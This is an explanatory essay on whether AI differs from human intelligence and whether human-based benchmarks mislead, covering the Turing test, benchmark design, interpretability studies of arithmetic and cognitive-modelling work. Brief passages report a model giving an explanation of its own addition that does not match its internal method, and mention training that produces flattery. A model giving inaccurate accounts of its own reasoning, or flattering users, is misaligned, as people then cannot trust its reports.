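# Is artificial intelligence unlike human intelligence, and do human benchmarks mislead us about it?

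## What does it mean to measure a machine against people?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) usually judge it by comparing it with people. They give a system exams written for students, compare its score with experts' scores, or work out how many hours a skilled person would need for the same task. Some researchers object that these systems are a different kind of intelligence, so comparing them with people hides some of what they can do and gives a false idea of the rest. Others defend the comparison, arguing that researchers know human abilities best and that most users want AI to do human work. The dispute also matters outside research because investors and governments plan around forecasts based on such comparisons.

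Two events on 24 November 2026 show how different one model's results can be. That day, two researchers at Google and one at the University of Illinois posted a proof of the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture. Hugo Hadwiger, a Swiss mathematician, had proposed in 1957 that eight smaller copies of any solid without dents or hollows are enough to cover it. By 2023, according to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026), mathematicians had proved only that 14 copies are enough. The new proof takes about six pages of elementary geometry, and Lean 4, a program that checks proofs line by line, confirmed it. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Cracks a 69-Year-Old Geometry Puzzle*, reports that an experimental system built around Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon found the outline of the proof with minimal human guidance.

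On the same day, Google released a test called Humanity's First Exam. It has 544 elementary prompts, grouped into 136 families of four variations. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives the example of listing the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four variations correctly on four attempts each, sixteen answers in all. Gemini 4 Carbon did this for 80.5% of the families, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

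The two results are not directly comparable, because the mathematicians worked with a system built around the model, while the examiners tested the model alone, without web search or code. The human raters who vetted the questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 97.8% of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who made errors at random at the raters' rate would get sixteen answers in a row right about one time in five. Real errors cluster on the harder questions, so the true figure would be higher. How foolish the model looks therefore depends a good deal on the scoring rule.

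According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% in early 2026 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables. The best human expert scored 88.6%. On ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, the model scored 32.2% and people scored 90.7%. Both tests use pictures, so weakness with images alone can't explain the model's uneven results.

Observers draw opposite lessons from this unevenness. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with its model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI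 'Godfather'* (2026) recounts. Both men measured AI against people, but they disagreed about which human feat should count.

### What a score is evidence of

The systems in these examples are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Bhatia wrote each solved game as a sentence, with sixteen symbols for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop at the end. A network that learns to predict the next symbol is in effect predicting the next move, although nobody has explained the game to it. Commercial models learn in the same way from an enormous body of human writing, and developers then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Mint's *You were once smarter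 than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes that mathematics suits this further training because answers are either right or wrong and the model can learn from its mistakes.

To compare the results, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The choice of tasks strongly affects the score. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) present Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 experts, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, which is why the first scores were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). Humanity's First Exam likewise includes only questions that models found hard and that at least three of four human raters got right. So neither exam's scores estimate what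 share of academic questions, or of everyday ones, a model can answer.

A further difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is named after. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, is named partly after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Yet Stanford HAI notes that the puzzles test one specific form of abstraction and pattern-finding. In *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, Scale AI similarly cautions that a high score on the exam it helped create "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI.

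Examiners can test human candidates less thoroughly because they can assume some abilities. A bar examiner never checks whether the candidate can read a clock or count the chairs in a courtroom, because people who can pass the bar exam can nearly always do those things too.

Psychologists also separate performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. A student with a fever performs below her competence. Humanity's First Exam measures something similar by comparing, for each of 18 models, the share of families it solved at least once with the share it solved without a single error. Faisal reports that the difference ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. How useful an occasional success is depends on the job. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard failed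 attempts and needs only one success, whereas someone who relies on a model to read a warning sign needs it to be right every time. This partly explains Gemini 4 Carbon's two results, since one came from scoring that rewarded a single success and the other from scoring that penalised every error.

### Four ways of using people as the measure

A human-based measure is any measure of AI whose tasks, scale or pass mark comes from human performance. The term covers at least four practices, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

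The oldest way to measure a machine against people is to test how well it can imitate them. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. This became known as the Turing test. Turing expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning.

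Turing acknowledged that a machine might fail his imitation game even though it does something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. A man who tried to pass for a machine would also fail, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

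That reply makes the game a sufficient but not a necessary test of thinking, so a machine that fails may still be able to think. A pass also doesn't show what else the machine can do. And the game rewards a machine for hiding its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a slow and slightly wrong answer helps the machine pass as human, and a judge who saw only that answer would learn nothing about how well the machine can add.

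People can also be the source of the test. Around 2021 OpenAI trained a model on school arithmetic and gave the same problems to children between nine and twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, and Mint quotes a researcher who remembers jumping up and down with joy. In 2023 the company's best model solved those problems easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Testers have since used bar exams and IQ tests in the same way. These tests are made up of tasks that some institution found useful for sorting people, so they rarely include tasks that everyone can do or that no one can.

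A third practice uses human scores as the pass mark. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same test. Stanford HAI sets this baseline at 100% to put very different benchmarks on one chart, so a model at 105% does 5% better than the people did. "Human level" on that chart can mean quite different levels of ability, depending on who the people were. For MMMU, the baseline is the score of the single best expert. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is the 81.2% scored by the experts who checked the questions, and models had reached 93% by 2025.

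Finally, a test can use human working time as its unit. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis worked with experts from 83 occupations to assemble 200 office and technical projects, each estimated to take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, met a weighted 56.6% of the requirements in the harder part of the test. Other researchers score a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. In both cases the hours measure human labour, and whether an eight-hour task is also harder for a model than a three-hour one has to be tested separately.

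### The argument, step by step

Critics of human-based measures rarely set out their whole case in one place. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI systems arise by a different process from human minds.
2. Their abilities therefore form a different profile, with different strengths and weaknesses.
3. Human-based tests sample abilities that people have, and rely on correlations between abilities that hold among people.
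4. Such tests therefore miss some AI abilities, and lead readers to conclude too much from some passes and too much from some failures.
5. Forecasts that rest on these tests therefore mislead.

Each step can fail separately. Different processes sometimes produce similar results; sharks and dolphins, for example, have much the same shape but very different ancestry. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may have acquired much of the human profile too, in which case step 2 fails even though step 1 holds. Step 3 describes some tests poorly. If a company wants building plans checked and the test is to check building plans, nobody needs to infer a general ability from the score. Step 4 depends on how large the errors are as well as whether they exist, and the correlations that hold among people may hold well enough among models too. On step 5, extending the trend of a flawed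 measure may still give good forecasts if the flaw stays constant.

The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to the early steps. For example, if the test questions leak into a model's training data, its score is too high no matter how humanlike its mind is.

### Four senses of "unlike"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "unlike", which can refer to at least four things.

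AI may be unlike human intelligence in origin. A child learns with a body, among other people, and from far less text than a language model reads. LeCun compared a 17-year-old's 20 hours of driving practice with billions of hours of training data, and one of his readers replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. They disagree about when the teenager's training began, but neither denies that the histories differ. Step 1 depends only on this difference in origin, which hardly anyone disputes.

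A second sense concerns inner working, the steps a system takes to get from question to answer. Scores are weak evidence about this, because two machines, or a machine and a person, can reach similar scores by different steps. On some planning puzzles, according to Stanford HAI, GPT-5 matches or beats LAMA, a conventional planning program. LAMA searches systematically through possible states, while a language model generates a plan from patterns it has learned.

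The opening examples illustrate a difference in profile, which is what researchers mean by jaggedness. Step 2 also requires this sense of difference. A difference in origin makes a difference in profile more likely but does not prove it.

Lastly, two test-takers can make different kinds of mistakes, whether or not their scores are equal. When people misread a clock in ClockBench, their median error was three minutes, while for the models it was between one and three hours. Someone who is three minutes off has understood the clock but misjudged the position of a hand. An answer that is two hours off suggests a different problem, perhaps confusing the two hands, and an examiner's experience with human mistakes is little help in diagnosing it.

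To say that AI is *fundamentally* unlike human intelligence adds to any of these the prediction that more training or larger models would not remove the difference. For origin this is trivially true, because further training cannot change a system's past. For profile and errors the prediction is risky, and several supposed examples have become less convincing. Around 2023 models notoriously miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but according to Mint, researchers inside the laboratories could already see that the next generation would not. On ClockBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2%, which is better but still poor. Stronger evidence for a fundamental difference comes from a 2025 study, described by Stanford HAI, in which researchers gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but still failed on distorted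 dials and thinner hands. That pattern would have to persist through several generations of models and much heavier training to support the claim that the difference is fundamental.

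## Do AI systems solve problems in ways people do not?

Critics who answer yes usually begin with how the systems came about. In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes animal intelligence, ours included, as a small region in a large space of possible intelligences. He points to the pressures of evolution, which shaped animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, compete for status and mates, and deal with friends and enemies. Failure at almost any task could be fatal, so an animal had to be passable at everything.

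Language models are shaped by different pressures than animals are. The first stage of training adjusts the network's billions of numerical settings so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. A later stage rewards correct solutions to problems. Developers also test versions on the public and keep the ones users return to. Karpathy thinks that the rewards produce a habit of guessing what task lies behind a question, and that the public tests produce flattery. He expects a model's abilities to be more uneven than an animal's, because a model does not die when it fails at a task such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

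Language models also learn from far more language than people do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers have since studied how its smallest version adds. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 100,000 times as much.

This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a child doesn't start from nothing. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, notes that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It can't have learned that by trial and error, so evolution must have built most of the skill into its brain. A new network inherits nothing like this, and Karpathy calls the first stage of training "our crappy evolution", a poor substitute for the real thing. On this view, we should compare the model's training text with the child's experience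 plus whatever evolution contributed, but nobody knows how to convert evolution's contribution into a number of words.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that inheritance explains the whole gap. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope less well with cases unlike those they were trained on. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but they also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever inferred that people have a better way of learning in addition to the head start evolution gives them.

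I would be a mistake to treat this as a measurement.

This is an expert's impression, and it concerns how much practice a skill takes, whereas most exams test the skill once it has been learned. Karpathy calls language models "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or might leave them as different from animals as planes are from birds. People also wrote the text, chose the examples and set the problems used to train the models. So they could still solve problems in human ways despite their unusual origin, and the only way to find out is to look at how they get their answers.

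### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, produces its answers. They built a more readable stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others on a given question, then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its answer changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

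When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

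The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in the tracing. They suggest that the model learned to add and to describe adding separately, with its descriptions imitating explanations people wrote down and its adding coming from adjustments to the network that no text describes. Examiners who ask a model to show its working therefore can't assume that its answer reports what happened inside it.

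The last-digit feature stores the answer for one pair of digits, but the model also uses it in text that isn't written as a sum. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in academic citations, where the model predicts the year of publication from a journal's volume number and founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Schoolchildren also memorise single-digit sums and use them in many settings, so this part of the method is closer to human arithmetic than the rest.

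These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools give a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then show only a small fraction of what the network does.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models store numbers. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three models represent a number *a* partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles. On a circle of period *T*, the position is (cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)), and the most important periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

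Adding two numbers then means adding their rotations around each circle. On the circle of period 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the halfway point, where numbers ending in 5 sit. On the circle of period 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. They found that in GPT-J, early parts of the network move the two numbers to the final position in the text, middle layers build the helix for the sum, and late layers convert that helix into the answer.

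To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix for the right one. This raised the network's score for the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for inserting everything the network had stored at that place and only 3.09 for a polynomial curve fitted to the same data. So the helix carries most of the information the model uses for addition. It worked less well on some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, where the model may be using structure that the helix leaves out.

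Researchers first saw such circles in toy networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Liu and colleagues with finding in 2022 that small networks succeed at modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, when they learn to place numbers on a circle. Nanda and colleagues then described the Clock method, and Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different method, which they called "Pizza". Researchers still disagree about how far the Clock method explains larger models. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each held by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm.

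More recent evidence favours a shared mechanism, at least in one model. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same circular mechanism for addition with plain numbers, weekdays and months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns that back into February. The researchers could change the month by rotating the circles, but they had to amplify the signal to many times its natural strength, and they call their account incomplete.

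These studies of how models add didn't examine any people. They compared a model's internal workings with the pen-and-paper procedure that schools teach. Someone who knows that 6 and 9 make 15 can't say how their brain produced the 15, and many adults would work out 36 plus 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. The studies show that a model can use a method quite unlike the one it describes, but they are weaker evidence that human brains do nothing similar.

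### The pull of likely words

Another approach is to predict a model's errors from its training. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from the study of animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of buried seeds, remember places better than related birds that bury fewer. Similarly, a model trained to predict internet text should show traces of that training on any task. In particular, it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

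In one of their eleven tasks, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The same rule decodes every message, and each message has exactly one solution. They prepared three sets of sentences. The likely set came from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the middle set, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, such as "jungle" for "bridge". For the unlikely set, they shuffled the words of the middle set into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

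This happens because the model in effect weighs how well a candidate answer fits the coded message against how likely that answer is as a piece of English. If it judged the fit perfectly, only one candidate would remain and its likelihood would not matter. In practice its judgement of fit is slightly imprecise, so several candidates remain and it leans towards the most likely one. For example, GPT-4 was given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" coded with a shift of 12 places, which is much rarer online than a shift of 13. It decoded the message as a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

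GPT-4 did worse on rare tasks as well as on tasks with rare answers. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula that turns Celsius into Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It spelled 99.9% of a list of test words correctly, so poor spelling wasn't the cause. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of such tasks would be harder than others for language models, not that the tasks were impossible. They used plain prompts that didn't ask the model to work step by step.

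That left open whether models trained to reason would show the same pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, and the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap came back only on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with *i*. But the model was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it generally produced more hidden reasoning for the unlikely ones.

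A cipher test of GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, supports the same conclusion. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy held steady from the first letter to the third only for ordinary English words with a shift of three places, the classic Caesar cipher. This is probably because the model had memorised that version.

All these models are now old. The o1-preview result is evidence that reasoning training reduces the effect without removing it, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a model from late 2026. A model that can write and run a short program can also avoid the problem, because the program shifts letters regardless of what they spell. People also tend to read the word they expect, but GPT-4 seems unusual in how much expectation affected its answers on a task with such a simple rule.

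### Pictures with invisible changes

The best-known evidence of non-human methods comes from image recognition, and most of it is older than today's language models. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples, and for some years most people regarded them as a defect, a sign that the networks had not really learned what a cat looks like.

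Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed another explanation in 2019. They made invisible changes to photographs until a network classified dogs as cats, for example. They then labelled those photographs "cat", which looked wrong to people, and trained a new network only on photographs altered and labelled in this way. The new network recognised real cats in ordinary photographs far more often than chance. The invisible patterns must therefore be real clues to what a picture shows. Ilyas and colleagues called them non-robust features, because a tiny alteration can reverse them. Training that rewards only correct labels does not favour the clues people use over these patterns.

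Defences have improved but still often fail. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best network correctly labelled about 74% of small test photographs under attack, while the best networks get nearly all of them right when the photographs are unaltered. They estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked photographs right, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed. Other experiments found that these alterations push people's guesses slightly in the same direction as the machine's. Human and machine vision differ greatly here, but less sharply than the early examples suggested.

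### Is an unfamiliar method a real ability?

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the mistake of treating a solution as not genuine just because the system reached it by a non-human method. An example would be saying that a model that adds correctly by turning circles only appears to add. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, not on whether it resembles a human one. They contrast a giant lookup table of memorised sums with a general algorithm for addition. A table that covers every pair of numbers up to 99 would score full marks on Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 problems but could not answer 100 plus 1. A general algorithm could, and it would be odd to deny that the algorithm adds just because a child adds differently.

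Real networks can be hard to classify as using either memorised answers or a general method. Claude's last-digit path uses a table, but the table has so few entries and so many uses that it works as part of a general method. A network can also contain both kinds of solution at once. Millière and Rathkopf describe how, in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a general circuit for modular addition had already formed while memorised answers were still causing errors on new problems. Test scores alone would not have revealed the circuit at that point.

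One might argue that the human way of solving problems is the right standard for models, because people are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept this standard as a starting point. They argue that we have to begin by looking for abilities we already know, but should be ready to revise the list as we learn how the models work. They also warn against defining an ability in terms of the human brain. If reasoning were defined as something only neurons can do, no experiment could show that a machine reasons.

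A better objection, consistent with all this, is that unfamiliar methods may fail where we don't expect it. McCoy and colleagues note that if a person decodes one message in the 13-place cipher, we might assume that they know the rule and could decode any other. GPT-4 could decode one message and fail on the next because the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. Something similar can happen with addition. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a small network trained to add long numbers handles each digit in a separate parallel stream, and that it did badly on one rare kind of sum.

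This objection doesn't show that the ability is fake, and Millière and Rathkopf could accept it, since they treat generality as something to test. But it does mean that a machine needs more testing than a person. Unlike a bar examiner, the tester can't assume related skills, and has to vary the wording, the numbers and the likelihood of the answer before concluding that the method is general. Even a general method may not be reliable. GPT-J seems to have one for addition, but it still got almost one in five two-digit sums wrong.

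Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning far from settled. That same year, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The dispute over how models reason matters less than it seems to when a proof checker can confirm the result. The method matters most when nobody will check the answer, because the user then has to rely on the model's past successes to predict whether it will succeed again.

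## How much do AI systems share with human minds?

The research on addition and ciphers found differences between models and people. Other researchers have looked for similarities and report them in what the systems do, how they represent information and how they organise their processing.

### Predicting what people choose

The largest test of whether AI behaves like people used Centaur, a language model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments in plain English, including gambling on slot machines, memorising digits and guessing the weather from tarot cards. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. The researchers left Meta's Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and used the transcripts to train a small add-on, equal to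 0.15% of its size, to predict the participants' responses.

They scored each model by taking the probability *p* it gave to each choice a person actually made and averaging −log *p* over all choices, so lower scores are better. On participants whose data they had held back from training, Centaur scored 0.44, the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared.

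Llama's score is more relevant here than Centaur's, because Centaur was trained to imitate people and its success at this isn't very surprising. Llama had learned mostly from ordinary text, yet it came close to theories that psychologists had built for the purpose. The comparison slightly favors both language models, because researchers normally fit a psychological model to each participant separately, and Binz and colleagues did not.

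Centaur could also predict people's choices when the experiments changed. One task in its training data involved spaceships travelling to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still predicted people's choices when the story was about magic carpets. It did the same for a slot-machine task with three machines, a number absent from its training data, and for logic questions based on the American law school entrance test. It predicted choices more accurately than Llama in all three cases, and more accurately than a psychological model in the first two. There was no psychological model to compare it with on the logic questions.

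Critics suspect that much of this success comes from a shortcut. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last choice, so a model given someone's earlier choices can predict the next one well without understanding the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when the text described no task, but lost to them on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

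Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tried something similar on the four tasks where Centaur did best. When they deleted everything except the list of keys pressed, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, Centaur still predicted the participants better than those models on all four. I think this second result is less damaging than it sounds, because the rest of the transcript plainly showed the participant pressing other keys. Centaur also did best with the genuine instructions, so it made some use of them.

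A harder test is to let the model play by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave Centaur two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns their payout rates swapped. People notice such a swap within several turns and change machines. Centaur shifted only weakly to the better machine, and in some runs it stayed with the worse one to the end. Llama without Centaur's extra training switched more clearly, although it was worse at predicting choices one at a time.

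The two teams disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues followed its choices from turn to turn and found that it did not explore more when it had more turns left. Both can be right, because Centaur could explore about as much as people on average without adjusting to the number of turns left.

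The plainest difference is in memory. Most people can repeat back a list of about seven digits. In *Large-scale models*, Peters (2025) summarises a test by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur repeated lists of up to 64 items perfectly. With longer lists, it recalled either everything or nothing, whereas people lose a few items at a time. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that such a model explains little about the mind, even where it predicts well, because it has none of the mind's basic limits.

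In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The paper treats this as a reason not to call Centaur a model of human thought. But the result is also some evidence of similarity between AI systems and human minds, since it means that ordinary language models already contain a good deal of information about how people choose.

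### Mistakes in common

Shared errors are better evidence of similarity than shared successes, since any two good methods will agree on the right answer. People often accept an invalid argument because they already believe its conclusion. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models share this weakness. The models were more accurate when the logic agreed with common knowledge than when it conflicted with it.

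Those models came before the training in step-by-step reasoning that is now common, so the effect may be smaller today. More recently, *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 language models and a group of people the same memory tasks. One task was to view a series of items and say whether each matched the one two steps back. Models and people were both more likely to give a false "match" to decoys designed to look familiar than to ordinary non-matching items. But the models also accepted 33% of the ordinary non-matching items, compared with 7% for people.

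The other tasks in *CogBattery* show the same mixture. Repeating digits backwards is harder than repeating them forwards for both groups. Models did much better than people on forward lists of nine digits, with 75% correct against 33%, but got only 61% on backward lists of three, where people got 96%. When the testers presented a list of words several times, people remembered about 1.5 more words each time and the models slightly fewer. The models could still see the earlier text, so these scores don't measure memory capacity in the human sense. They do show that the same version of a task can be harder for both models and people even when their patterns of scores are very different.

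### Do different networks arrive at the same map?

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers can't compare representations from two networks directly, because the numbers mean different things in each. But they can compare which items each network places close together.

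*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) measures how similarly two networks represent the same items by counting shared neighbours. For each item *x*, it finds the *k* nearest items in network A, A(*x*), and in network B, B(*x*). The score for *x* is the share of neighbours that appear in both sets, |A(*x*) ∩ B(*x*)| / *k*, and the overall score is the average across all items. For example, if each network has ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a beagle and four of them are the same, the photograph's score is 0.4. The method can also compare a vision model with a language model by giving one photographs and the other their captions.

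"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that vision models had more similar internal representations when they were good at many tasks, and that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. It argues that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because the paper treats pictures and texts as different shadows of the same world.

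The agreement is far from complete, though. The highest scores between vision and language models were around 0.16 out of 1. That is well above chance, which would be about 0.01 for two unrelated networks when comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

Part of the trend came from the way researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that common similarity scores rise when networks become deeper or wider, even if the networks have nothing more in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only the similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the space then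 disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, even when one network processed pictures and the other text.

Philosophers have raised a separate doubt about what the agreement means. If part of a network responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it is unclear whether it represents horses or "horses or cows in the dark". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the kind of statistics Huh and colleagues used can't settle such questions, and that two networks may agree because both learned the same accidental pattern. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic reading, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

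### Comparing models with brains

Two networks can be similar to each other and still differ from people, so comparing AI systems with human minds requires human data. Researchers usually scan people's brains while they read or make choices, give a language model the same text, and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal numbers. They then test the formula on scans they did not use to fit it.

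Binz and colleagues scanned the brains of 94 people playing a version of the spaceship task. Centaur's representations predicted the scans better than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. They repeated the test with five people who each read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's predictions were again slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any single layer of the network. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models with no special training on the task closely matched brain scans. They add that a model and a brain may match simply because both are responding to the same events in the same order.

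*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) connects this work to the Platonic hypothesis. If larger and better models approach a common picture of the world, and brains share it, then those models should match brains more closely. The paper reviews 25 brain-scanning studies and finds that their results broadly support this prediction. The caution of Gröger and colleagues may apply here too, since a bigger network gives the similarity formula more numbers to work with.

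A 2024 experiment by Greta Tuckute and colleagues is harder to explain away. They used a language model to choose new sentences that should raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, then tested the sentences by scanning new participants. The sentences had the predicted effects. The model must therefore hold information about what affects activity in those areas, though this doesn't show that it processes sentences as the brain does.

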